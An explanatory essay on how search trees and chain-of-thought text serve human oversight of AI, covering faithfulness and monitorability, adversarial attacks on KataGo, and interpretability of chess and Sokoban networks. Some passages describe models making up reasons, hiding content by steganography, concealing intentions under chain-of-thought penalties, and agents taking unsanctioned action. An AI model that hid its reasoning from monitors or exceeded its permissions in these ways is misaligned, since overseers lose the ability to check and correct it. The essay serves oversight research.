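# Search Trees and Free-Form Reasoning as Records for Human Oversight

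## Two kinds of reasoning record and what an overseer needs from them

Many AI systems leave a record of how they reached a decision. A chess program that looks ahead builds a structure of positions, moves and scores. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, writes out text before it gives its answer. Overseers read these records to check single decisions and to catch bad behavior early. Because the records are long, they often have a second AI model read them. How much overseers can learn depends on the kind of record and on what they are looking for.

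### One decision, recorded twice

Take an invented case. A dispatch system at a medical depot has to get a van of refrigerated vaccine to a clinic that closes at 5 p.m., and there are three roads. If the system works by search, an overseer might find this:

| Route | Prior | Predicted result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.60 | Arrives 4:20 p.m. | 0.82 |
| Coast road | 0.30 | Arrives 4:45 p.m. | 0.71 |
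| Mountain pass | 0.10 | Arrives 4:05 p.m. if the road is dry | 0.64 |

The van takes the highway. A language model might reach the same choice and leave this instead:

> The clinic closes at five. The pass is fastest, but rain is forecast, and it would be bad if a van carrying vaccine got stuck there. The coast road is fine, but a bit tight. The highway has a toll, and the depot asked to keep costs down, but the toll is four dollars and the doses are worth thousands, so I'll choose the highway.

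The table is a small *search tree*, a branching record of the states a system considered, the moves between them and the score it gave to each. Real trees are many moves deep. Two parts of the system usually supply the numbers. The *policy*, or *prior*, selects moves worth considering before any search begins, and the *value function* estimates how good a state is. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), the computer scientist Yann LeCun explains that a search needs both because one proposes branches and the other evaluates them, which lets the system prune a tree that would otherwise grow exponentially.

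In games, a common way to grow the tree is *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS). *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes the version that Google DeepMind's game programs use. The search starts from the current position, adds a branch for each legal move and assigns each branch a prior probability. It then runs simulations, each of which starts at the top of the tree and chooses a move at every position until it reaches a position that the search has not yet expanded. The value function scores that position, and the search carries the score back up to every position along the path. The search visits promising moves more often. After a set number of simulations, the program picks its move.

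The paragraph about the van is a *chain of thought*, or *reasoning trace*, which is the text a language model writes before its answer. Developers can use an *outcome reward*, which depends only on the final answer or result, to train a model to write such text. For the dispatch model, the reward would depend on whether the vaccine arrived in time, regardless of what the model wrote about tolls. The alternative is *process supervision*, which is feedback on each step of the reasoning. People can give that feedback, or developers can train a *process reward model* (PRM) to score each step.

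### The standard and the estimate

Each score in the table is a *value judgment*, which combines a *standard* for what counts as good with an *estimate* of how well the option meets it. The table gives the estimates to two decimal places but doesn't state the standard. The highway's 0.82 could be the chance of arriving before five, or a blend of punctuality, fuel and the driver's safety. The paragraph has roughly the opposite fault. It lists several standards (the closing time, the state of the doses, the cost), but its estimates are vague phrases like "a bit tight".

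In a board game this hardly matters, because everybody knows the standard. The objective is to win, as LeCun points out in LeCun and Manyika, and finished games show whether the value function was too high or too low at a given move. An overseer can likewise check an estimate against what happens, but results do not correct the standard itself. If the depot never told the system that the driver's safety counts, punctual deliveries will not reveal the omission, however many there are.

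LeCun had already drawn much the same line inside a machine. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes an agent with a cost module in two parts. The intrinsic cost, IC(*s*), is hard-wired and measures how bad a state *s* is at that moment. The critic, TC(*s*), is trainable and predicts the intrinsic costs still to come. The agent tries to keep the sum low:

C(*s*) = IC(*s*) + TC(*s*)

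In the simplest training scheme, the critic retrieves a past state from memory, along with the intrinsic cost a little later, and learns to reduce the squared difference between that cost and its own prediction. So the intrinsic cost is roughly the standard for the critic's estimates. But the intrinsic cost is a weighted sum of separate terms, and another module, the configurator, changes the weights from task to task. The configurator can also direct the critic to subgoals. Because the weights change while the terms stay fixed, an auditor would need both the list of terms and the weights in use when the decision was made.

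### Legible, faithful, monitorable

*Legibility* is how easily a person can read and follow a record. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) want AI developers to report it on a scale from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). The rating covers only readability, not whether the reasoning is correct or whether the model used it.

That last matter is *faithfulness*, or how far a record reflects the computation that produced the decision. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) set a demanding test for it in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. A written step counts as faithful only if the model's internal activity encodes the step's content and this encoding helps cause the output.

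*Monitorability* is how well a monitor can detect or predict a given behavior from the available record. It depends on both the record and the monitor, and Li and colleagues require the monitor to beat a simple baseline on held-out cases. Davies and Bearman add a practical comparison of how much better a monitor does with the chain of thought than with the system's actions alone.

A record can have either legibility or faithfulness without the other, as the van example shows. If the dispatch model always picks whichever road the request lists first and then makes up reasons, its paragraph would still earn a 4 for legibility but would be unfaithful. Now suppose the search system keeps a log of ten thousand simulations, with every road and junction coded as a number. The log is a faithful record of the search because each entry fed into the choice, but hardly anyone could follow it.

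Monitorability does not simply track either property. The made-up paragraph still lets a monitor catch a model overriding an instruction to save money, because it plainly states the toll, the instruction and the choice, whatever caused that choice. The faithful log would not help someone check whether the model disregarded the driver's safety if the scores never separated safety from speed. Li and colleagues' case studies include a monitor that failed despite causal evidence for faithfulness and one that succeeded even though faithfulness was unverified.

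Readable text can be unfaithful in at least three ways, and no single test catches all three. A model may make up its reasons after reaching an answer. Davies and Bearman describe the other two. A model may need the extra computation that writing gives it, while the words do not reflect that computation. Or it may use steganography, hiding content in its choice and order of words so that an ordinary reader sees nothing odd.

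### Three questions for any record

The same questions apply to a chess engine's tree and a chatbot's paragraph:

1. What is missing from the record?
2. If someone changes the record, does the decision change?
3. Where do the standard and the estimate sit?

A search tree leaves out options that the policy ruled out. For example, if the policy rated taking a ferry to the clinic near zero, the search may never simulate it, and the overseer has no score to question. Anything the model worked out without writing it down is missing from a chain of thought. What the overseer can see also depends on which version of the reasoning they have. Li and colleagues distinguish between the raw trace, the summary that a provider may release in its place, and the explanation that a user sees on the screen. Summarizing can remove hedges and reversals and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

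The second question calls for an experiment, at least in principle. If someone replaces 0.82 with 0.50 in the table, a program that picks the highest score will send the van by the coast road. The scores determine the choice because a programmer wrote the program that way. If someone deletes the sentence about rain from the paragraph, the model may still choose the highway, and nobody can tell by reading whether it will. The guarantee for the table covers only the step from scores to choice, not how the value function produced 0.82.

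On the third question, a standard can be in a line of code, in a reward that developers used during training, in human judges' ratings, or spread through a neural network's weights without being written down anywhere. The estimate can be somewhere else. An overseer who finds only the estimate can check whether the system is accurate but may still not know what it is estimating.

### Explicit objectives or ordinary language

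LeCun advocates building AI around explicit objectives. In a 2022 paper, he compares several ways to specify an agent's behavior. Engineers can program the behavior directly, define an objective and let the agent find actions that satisfy it, train the agent to copy a teacher, or have it infer an objective from what the teacher does. LeCun prefers defining the objective to programming the behavior because designing a goal is simpler than designing a complete behavior, and because an agent with an objective can adapt to changed conditions in which a fixed behavior could fail.

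That comparison is with hand-programming, but LeCun draws the comparison with language models more plainly in his lectures. In *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) calls for systems that are "controllable & safe" by design rather than by fine-tuning. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he adds that language models currently rely on fine-tuning for this.

The proposed agent perceives the state of the world and chooses an initial sequence of actions. A world model predicts the states that would follow, and the cost module adds up their costs. The agent revises the sequence until the cost is low, carries out the first action or two, and starts again. The 2024 slides divide the objective into a task objective, which measures distance from the goal, and guardrail objectives, which are fixed terms meant to ensure safety. The guardrails apply to every predicted state, so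 the agent will reject a plan that reaches the goal through a dangerous state unless the task term outweighs them. LeCun's example is a trip from an office at New York University to Paris. The top level of the plan minimizes the distance to Paris and gives the level below the subgoal of minimizing the distance to the airport. That lower level plans how to get to the street and into a taxi. Each level has its own guardrails.

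This appeals to anyone who has to govern such a system, because they could read the objective before the agent acts and afterwards ask which prediction and which cost led to a given action. In a lecture at Brown University, LeCun also said that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that acting in this way "might be dangerous" (*In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, Brown University, 2026).

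The slides also give a mathematical argument that language models are uncontrollable. If each token (a word or part of a word) has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, then an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a thousand-token answer is correct about 37 percent of the time. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. A chain of thought in which the model notices a mistake and goes back violates the second assumption, so the case for explicit objectives should not rely on this argument.

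One of its harder problems is that someone must write the right objective. LeCun lists finding human pain unpleasant as a possible intrinsic cost, but that is much harder to write as a formula than a robot's battery level. A hard-wired term for pain would also depend on a perception module that learned to represent the world, so an error in what the module learned would become an error in what the term measures. This kind of planning also doesn't have to leave a readable tree. Tree search is one option in the 2022 paper, alongside methods that adjust a whole plan by following the slope of the cost. In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun wants the search to run in an abstract space of continuous representations rather than in language, so an overseer could end up with exact costs attached to states that no person can interpret. The 2022 paper also describes training a fast, reactive policy to imitate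 the planner's results, after which the agent can act without producing a plan to inspect.

The rival view is that ordinary language can show intentions that a column of scores cannot. If the dispatch system's value function came to favor roads where the depot loses the van's tracking signal, the table could look exactly as it does now. A language model with the same preference might write that nobody will notice a detour on the coast road, and a monitor could flag the sentence before the van leaves. Davies and Bearman call the chain of thought a "window" on a system's decision-making and count monitoring it among the most effective oversight tools for current systems, a judgment they share with a 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues. Davies and Bearman's main example is a hacking incident in which OpenAI's agents took unsanctioned action involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts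 AI models. OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the activity had it been running. That claim deserves somewhat less weight because OpenAI is judging its own unused safeguard.

A model may stop writing down its intentions. Davies and Bearman warn that training which penalizes particular content in the chain of thought can lead a model to hide an intention while keeping the behavior. Even so, free-form reasoning has the better evidence for now, because language models that write out their reasoning are in wide use and people have tested monitors on them. LeCun's architecture is still a research program, though Brown University reports that his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop world models.

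How useful each kind of record is also depends on which failure the overseer is worried about. A guardrail cost is a good defense against a system that pursues its stated goal by unacceptable means. It protects much less against an unstated goal that training introduced by accident, which is where reasoning written in plain English is most useful.

### Where the two kinds overlap

The two kinds of record can overlap, and a language model can produce either. The paragraph about the van contains a tree, with three branches and a rough verdict on each, and a tree can have sentences for nodes. Schultz and colleagues separate *external planning*, where a program outside the language model runs the search, from *internal planning*, where the model works through the possibilities in its own text. They class Tree of Thought as external because an outer loop searches over reasoning steps that a language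 model writes. They also built an internal version for board games by turning search trees into lines of text and training a model to produce such text, including the scores. The overseer then reads a search tree that is also model-written text. In the external version, program code works out the final move from the search, whereas in the internal version the model writes the move the same way it wrote the rest of the text, and only its training makes the move agree with the scores.

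## AlphaZero and KataGo: a complete search tree scored by a neural network

Board games are the most favorable case for an overseer trying to understand a decision just by reading a search tree. The rules and the standard are fixed, and a program can store every position it examines.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind described in 2018, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. KataGo is an open-source Go program that uses the same basic method. Researchers have studied it heavily because anyone can run it. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

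In both programs, a single neural network supplies the policy and the value function, which estimates the chance of winning. During training, the program plays itself and uses search to pick its moves. The network is then adjusted so that the policy imitates the results of the search and the value function predicts who won. The policy's prior for a move therefore roughly summarizes the results of earlier searches.

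### How the search grows the tree

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, set out KataGo's version of MCTS in enough detail to follow by hand. It repeats the first four of these steps until its budget of simulations, or *visits*, runs out:

1. Selection: at each position from the current one (the *root*) down, the program takes the move with the highest selection score.
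2. Expansion: it adds the first new position that it reaches to the tree.
3. Evaluation: the network returns a value for that position and a prior for each move from there.
4. Backing up: the program adds the new value to the running average of every position along the path and raises each visit count by one.
5. Choice: when the budget runs out, the program picks its move at the root according to the visit counts.

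The selection score for a move *a* in a position *s* is

Q(*s*,*a*) + *c* · P(*s*,*a*) · √N(*s*) / (1 + N(*s*,*a*))

Q(*s*,*a*) is the average value of the positions the search has reached through the move, from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. P(*s*,*a*) is the move's prior. N(*s*) is the number of visits to the position, and N(*s*,*a*) is how many of those visits continued with this move. The constant *c*, set by the programmer, controls how much the search explores. Q favors moves that have done well so far, and the rest of the formula adds a bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits. The bonus shrinks as a move collects visits and slowly rises again while the search visits other moves.

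An untried move has no average yet, so KataGo sets its Q to the average of the position above it, minus a penalty that grows with the total prior of the moves the search has already tried. This Q is therefore a placeholder and contains no evidence about the move itself.

*Exploring LZ's search algorithm*, a worked example on a Go forum, follows the same kind of calculation in Leela Zero, another open-source program. It points out that the prior is the only number that stays the same on repeated visits. If the first value for a move is wrong, later evaluations can bring the average closer to the true value, but a wrong prior stays in the formula for the whole search and the other terms have to outweigh it.

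The program chooses by visits rather than by average value because an average over two or three visits can be a fluke, while a move collects hundreds of visits only if its average stays high. KataGo picks each move with probability proportional to its visit count, N(*s*,*a*), raised to the power 1/τ, where τ is a setting called the temperature. At a low temperature, it nearly always plays the most visited move.

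### A move that gets one visit

Suppose *c* is 1.5 and the root has had 100 visits, so √N(*s*) is 10. Move A has 90 of those visits, move B has one, and the other nine are spread over moves that don't matter here.

| Move | Prior | Visits | Q | Bonus | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 90 | 0.55 | 1.5 × 0.70 × 10 / 91 = 0.115 | 0.665 |
| B | 0.02 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.5 × 0.02 × 10 / 2 = 0.150 | 0.650 |
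| B, if its prior were 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.5 × 0.20 × 10 / 2 = 1.500 | 2.000 |

The search visits A next. If B's prior were 0.20 and everything else stayed the same, B would score 2.0 and the search would visit B instead.

The search can still return to B despite its low prior. If the Q values stay the same and no other move overtakes, B gets its second visit after A has had 12 more, but its third only when the root has had nearly 180 visits. With the higher prior, B would get the next 17 visits in a row.

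B's Q of 0.50 comes from a single evaluation of the position right after the move. If B is a sacrifice that gains an advantage six moves later, that evaluation will reflect the advantage only if the network already recognizes the pattern.

An auditor can read all of this in the log, except the reason for the 0.02. Perhaps the search tried moves like B thousands of times during training and they turned out badly. Or perhaps it rarely tried them because their priors were already low, and the policy then learned to keep them low. Either history could produce the same number, so an auditor would need the training records or a look inside the network to tell them apart. Researchers have tried to look inside the network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero.

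### What an auditor can check

KataGo's documentation includes a sample log from a 500-visit search of an early position with four stones on the board. One move had a prior of 0.89 and received 495 visits. Three others, with priors of about 0.02 or less, received four visits between them. The log lists no other moves, although roughly 350 more were legal. The policy may well have been right about this position, but it did almost all of the narrowing down before the search began.

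From a full log, an auditor can verify:

- which legal moves the search tried and which it never opened
- how many visits each move received, and whether the selection rule accounts for them
- whether each backed-up value is the average of the evaluations beneath it
- whether the final choice fits the visit counts

The network supplies a prior for every move and a value for every new position, without giving reasons for either. Everything else in the log is calculated from those numbers.

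An auditor needs the full tree to recompute the averages, but by default KataGo's analysis tool reports only a summary, which lists each move tried at the root with its statistics and likeliest continuation. If the user has switched on a setting that saves time on symmetrical positions, some moves in the report were never searched, and their statistics are copied from a mirror-image move. The log marks these moves, but a hurried reader could miss the label.

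The tool does let an auditor do more than read the search tree. It can print the network's prior for the whole board and its estimate of the win rate before any search, which shows how much the search changed that estimate. It can also restrict the search to chosen moves, so an auditor who suspects that move B was underrated can force ten thousand visits into it and see whether its Q rises. If it does, B's low prior had kept the original search from exploring it enough. If it doesn't, the auditor has learned only that B scores poorly under this particular value function.

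The standard is easier to inspect than the estimates. KataGo's search maximizes a "utility" that combines the win rate with the expected score, and a configuration file sets the weight of each. This is close to the explicit objective that LeCun wants.

### Putting a tree into words

Few people could use such a log directly, because the tree is lopsided, its numbers come from thousands of simulations, and a user's question, such as "why not the other road?", rarely matches a single entry. Several groups have tried to generate explanations from the tree, mostly for planners simpler than KataGo.

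An earlier method, LogiEx, sorts the question into a predefined type and translates it into a formal logical expression about the tree. It then evaluates the expression against the recorded search, which ties the answer to the record, and has a language model put the result into prose. But experts have to write the question types, templates and variables by hand and may have to redo them even after a small change to the task, according to Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*.

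Lu and colleagues replace the logic with a language model (Llama 3.3) that works from the recorded statistics. The model first turns a user's question into a structured query naming its type, the state and the action. A rule-based check then decides whether the tree holds enough evidence to answer. If the question is about a branch that the search barely explored, the system can run more simulations from that point before it answers. This is a sensible response to the problem of move B. The model then writes an explanation from visit counts, average values and risk figures.

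They tested it on 21 handwritten questions about FrozenLake, a small grid world in which an agent crosses slippery ice without falling into holes. The model identified the right state for 20 questions but the right action for only 15. The evidence check was correct every time. Of the final explanations, 15 mentioned all the key evidence covered by the test, but the test didn't measure whether the reasoning was sound.

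In one printed example, the system was asked why the agent went left and answered that moving down had a high risk rate of 34.1 percent. Later, the same answer put the risk of moving down at 78.4 percent and the risk of the chosen move at 58.4 percent. The tree may have been accurate, but someone who reads only the first part of the answer gets a wrong number and a reason that makes no sense, since 34.1 is lower than 58.4. A language model that explains a search tree can reintroduce the faithfulness problems that the tree was supposed to avoid.

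Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, look for better data for explanations in the add-ons that make MCTS play better. Some of these add-ons collect statistics that also help to explain a move. One keeps the average result of each move across all positions. Another does this for pairs of consecutive moves, so it shows how well a move works as a reply. A third tracks the best and worst results still possible in each branch, which lets the program mark a branch as a proven win or loss. None of these add-ons needs expert knowledge of the game, and their agent runs in Ludii, a system with more than 1,400 games.

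In a game of Breakthrough, for example, the agent chose a move that scored poorly on average across all positions (0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1), but scored 0.72 as a reply to the opponent's previous move and 0.75 in the current position. A reader can tell from these scores that the move is a good answer to a specific threat, but couldn't tell that from a visit count alone. Proven wins are even more valuable because they follow from the rules and don't depend on an estimate.

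The generated text can also mislead. In a game of Gomoku (five in a row), the explanation described 89 of the 221 available moves as having a "decisive advantage" and then called the position balanced. Most of those apparent wins probably rest on only a few simulations each, but the wording makes them sound well established. The agent preferred a move with an estimated win probability of 54.91 percent over 95 moves with higher estimates, and the text correctly identified the additional statistic that decided the choice.

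Both projects are early demonstrations. Lu and colleagues evaluated components and left user studies to future work. Kowalski and colleagues presented sample positions with the text their program produced. Neither group measured whether readers of the explanations can predict the agent's moves or catch its mistakes, which is what an overseer would most want to know.

### Checking KataGo against perfect play

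A good explanation of the tree still doesn't show whether the network's values are right. To check them, an auditor needs an independent answer. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) had one for a special class of Go endgames, in which safe stones divide the board into small separate contests. An exact solver can find every winning move in these positions.

Their hardest sets were adapted from 22 textbook problems in which White wins by half a point with perfect play. On the original versions, KataGo's strong network picked a correct move 58 percent of the time with no search and 74 percent with 100 visits. They then doubled the number of visits ten times, to 102,400, and the success rate rose at first and then began to fall.

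In one position, KataGo chose a winning move after about 1,600 visits. With more visits, the value of that move dropped and KataGo switched to a losing one. A person reading the tree would have had no warning, because the win rates of the losing moves stayed high throughout. In another position, only one move wins, but after 25,600 visits nearly all of the search was going to a different move.

These are composed puzzles with very small margins, and KataGo did much better in easier positions. When it played matches against the solver from a larger set of winning endgames, it kept the win in 90.8 percent of them. Even so, a move's visit count measures how strongly the search preferred it, given the network's values, and not how sure one can be that the move is correct.

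### An opponent that wins by playing badly

Wang and colleagues looked for larger errors by training a second program, the *adversary*, solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own turns. It could feed positions into KataGo's network and see the outputs, but it had no access to the weights. In its search, it sampled KataGo's replies from KataGo's policy instead of assuming that KataGo would play as the adversary did.

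The first adversary exploited passing. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules in use, a region doesn't count for a player while enemy stones remain in it. The adversary left stray stones in KataGo's territory, KataGo passed as if it had already won, and the adversary passed too and took the game. The adversary won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's value output after its final move put its chance of winning above 99.5 percent, but it won only 1.2 percent of them. The rules that define a win were correct and available to anyone, so the error was in KataGo's estimate.

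Wang and colleagues blocked this trick by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing was safe, and then trained a new adversary. This one lures KataGo into surrounding a small group of stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The adversary then surrounds and captures the ring. A human player can see the danger coming, and the adversary loses to amateurs. Yet it won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Training the adversary took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

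Giving KataGo more search lowered the adversary's win rate, but the adversary still won most games. It won 82 percent of 50 games when KataGo had a million visits per move and 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo had ten million. With ten million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

To find out where the limit lay, Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had one last chance to win, all from games it lost to an earlier version of the adversary. KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten with 1,600 visits, but found a winning move in eight with 500,000. The final version of the adversary, which had trained against opponents with deeper search, set its traps about eight moves before the capture instead of six. The researchers took five positions from games this version won against KataGo at a million visits. Even with a billion visits, KataGo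 chose a losing move in all five.

The averaging step explains much of this. Averaging over thousands of positions cancels most random errors, but the network misjudges ring-shaped groups in the same way nearly every time, so averaging more visits repeats the mistake. The search can correct the value only by reaching positions where the capture is so close that the network judges them correctly. To reach them, the search must follow the right sequence of moves, and the priors that guide it come from the same network.

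An auditor watching the log during such a game would see nothing alarming for most of it, because KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99 percent and then collapsed, often a single move before the capture. The adversary's own network gave less confident estimates on the same positions, and they changed more gradually. An auditor could therefore run a second evaluator with a different training history over the same tree and look for large disagreements. This check can fail because two evaluators can share a flaw, and this flaw turned out to be common. The adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against another program, ELF OpenGo, without training against either.

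The most useful record was the adversary's games. A Go expert on the team studied them and learned to carry out the attack unaided. The expert beat KataGo at 100,000 visits and won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo bot on a public server, then beat the bot again after giving it a nine-stone head start. Players had analyzed games with KataGo for years, with its win rates and preferred lines on the screen, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited the weakness before.

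### Attempts to repair the evaluator

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of training games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the updated networks, and it won 47 percent of games against a May 2023 network at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own approach, with more than twice as much of the special training. The second was nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and a new adversary then learned to beat KataGo. The third was a different network architecture. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighborhoods, and some people suspected that this made large rings hard to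 recognize. The team therefore trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

All three systems lost to newly trained adversaries. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit whose staff worked on the study, reports a further result at a higher search budget in *Beyond the Board*.

| System under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Source |
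|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no special training | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| Same | Same | 10,000,000 | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Same | Same | 65,536 | 27% | *Beyond the Board* |
| Same | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
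| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Final-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Same | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Same | Same | 4,096 | 4% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The rows show that how much deep search helps depends on the attack. Against the separately trained adversary, going from 512 to 4,096 visits nearly solved the problem. Against the larger ring, KataGo still lost more than half its games at 65,536 visits, about a thousand times the number at which Tseng and colleagues consider the December 2023 network superhuman. The rows don't cleanly rank the defenses, because some adversaries had far more training than others.

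The successful ring attacks differed mainly in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the stones inside it. Humans find all the versions about equally easy to handle, but a network that had learned to handle one often failed on the next. In the "gift" attack, which does not involve rings, KataGo gives its opponent two stones in a situation where the rules forbid it to recapture. One of the network's inputs marks the forbidden moves, but this did not ensure that the network used that information.

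Tseng and colleagues conclude that the architecture isn't the cause and suspect self-play. A program that plays only itself may never have to learn to judge a ring correctly, because neither side can punish the error. They suggest training against a much wider range of attacks, or against a population of different opponents. They also found that defending against any single fixed attack takes little compute, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

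Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) report a more hopeful result in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. Their network alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They tested it and a purely convolutional network against the original adversary, playing 30 games from each of 24 openings that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost to the attack in 70.4 percent of games and the mixed network in 23.9 percent. The mixed network also predicted more accurately which side would end up owning the stones in the ring, so the improvement seems to come from better evaluation rather than from avoiding rings.

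But both networks were small, they had learned from human games instead of self-play, and the adversary had no chance to adapt. The last limitation probably matters most. The vision transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained lost only 2.5 percent of games to the original adversary at 512 visits. After they retrained the adversary against it, the transformer lost 78 percent of games, even with 128 times as much search.

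## Leela Chess Zero's network: look-ahead that leaves no written record

An auditor can trace every number in a KataGo log except the priors and values, which come straight from the network. If the search is switched off and the program plays the move with the highest prior, the record shrinks to one list of probabilities. Experiments on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that learns in much the same way as AlphaZero, suggest that some planning still happens inside the network when the search is off.

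Leela's network plays well on its own. A bot that used only the policy reached ratings above 2600 in fast games on the chess site Lichess, far above most amateurs though below the best humans. The network is a 15-layer transformer, the design behind most language models. It keeps a list of numbers, called *activations*, for each of the 64 squares. In every layer, *attention heads* move information between squares, and the network updates each square's list. After the last layer, a policy head turns the lists into a probability for each legal move, and a value head turns them into the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. All of this happens in one pass, which leaves no written record of the intermediate steps.

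### Look-ahead in a single pass

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested whether that single pass takes later moves into account. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles in which only one first move wins, and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solves and a much smaller network does not. In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A network that looks ahead would need information about h4 to choose the knight move, whereas that information would be of little use to a network that had only learned that such knight moves tend to be good.

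The researchers' main method was *activation patching*. They made a second version of each position with one small change, such as an extra pawn, that spoils the winning move but barely changes the smaller network's output. They ran Leela's network on both versions, then ran it on the original again with the activations of one square in one layer replaced by those from the altered version. If the winning move's probability fell, that square's activations held information the choice depended on.

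Patching the square where the player's follow-up move would land (h4 in the example) in layer 10 had an average effect equivalent to cutting the winning move's probability from 50 percent to 13 percent. Excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most influential other square had a smaller average effect, equivalent to a cut from 50 to about 37 percent.

One attention head in layer 12 often carried information from the follow-up move's landing square back to the first move's landing square. The researchers set that connection, one of roughly 1.5 million numbers in the network's attention, to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this reduced the probability the network gave the winning move from, say, 50 percent to 18 percent or lower. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

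Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. For example, 29 "rook heads" link squares a rook could travel between. When the follow-up was a rook move, the team blocked these heads from carrying information away from the square where the rook would land, to prevent the network from computing what the rook would do there. In 60 percent of the puzzles, blocking the heads that matched the piece making the follow-up move lowered the winning move's probability by at least as much as in the previous example.

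Finally, they trained a *probe*, a small separate model that predicts a fact from the network's activations. Counting each player's move as one turn, the probe identified the landing square of the move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy. The same kind of probe was right only 15 percent of the time on a network with random weights, so the probe can't have been solving the puzzles itself. The evidence that the network uses this information comes from the patching and blocking experiments, since a probe can only show that the information is present.

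These are hard puzzles that the network gets right, and most of them involve a sacrifice. In 83 percent, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece there. The effects were weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues also followed only the best line of play, so they could not tell whether the network compares several lines, as a search does.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network held information about the fifth and even the seventh move of a line, counting both players' moves, though the probe's accuracy fell with distance and the seventh seems close to the limit. To study alternative lines, Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which the network gave two first moves a probability of about one half each. Patching the follow-up square of one line often raised the probability of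 the other line's first move, as one would expect if the network were comparing the two.

The head in layer 12 seemed to respond to certain arrangements of landing squares, whether they came early or late in the line, and it mattered more when checkmate was near. A general method of looking ahead could produce that result, but Cruz could not rule out sophisticated matching against a large stock of tactical patterns. The difference may not matter much for oversight, since in both cases the network uses information about later moves that never appears in its output.

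### Reading and changing a plan in Sokoban

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) went further in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* and made a network carry out a different plan. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. It can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the level impossible. The agent is *model-free*, which means its designers gave it no model of the game for trying out moves. They gave it no search procedure either, but it processes each board several times before it acts.

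The researchers guessed that a plan would be spread over the squares of the grid. For each square, they trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. They got the correct labels by watching the agent finish the level. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and in some levels the agent started on an obvious route and replaced it once it turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, the arrows matched its later behavior more closely.

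They then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations of squares along the short route, and the pattern for a direction to those of a square at the start of the long route. When they did this in the agent's last layer, it took the long route in 98.8 percent of levels about walking and 80.6 percent of levels about pushing a box. With random patterns of similar size, the rates were 27.8 and 4.1 percent. The rate for boxes was lower in earlier layers, at 56.2 percent in the first.

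So researchers can read, and even edit, a plan that was never written down. But Bush and colleagues had to guess what form the plan would take before they could train a probe to find it. Their guess was reasonable for a small grid, where moves and squares correspond neatly to positions inside the network. Guessing would be much harder for a system whose plans involve people, money or computer code.

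### Forgotten puzzles

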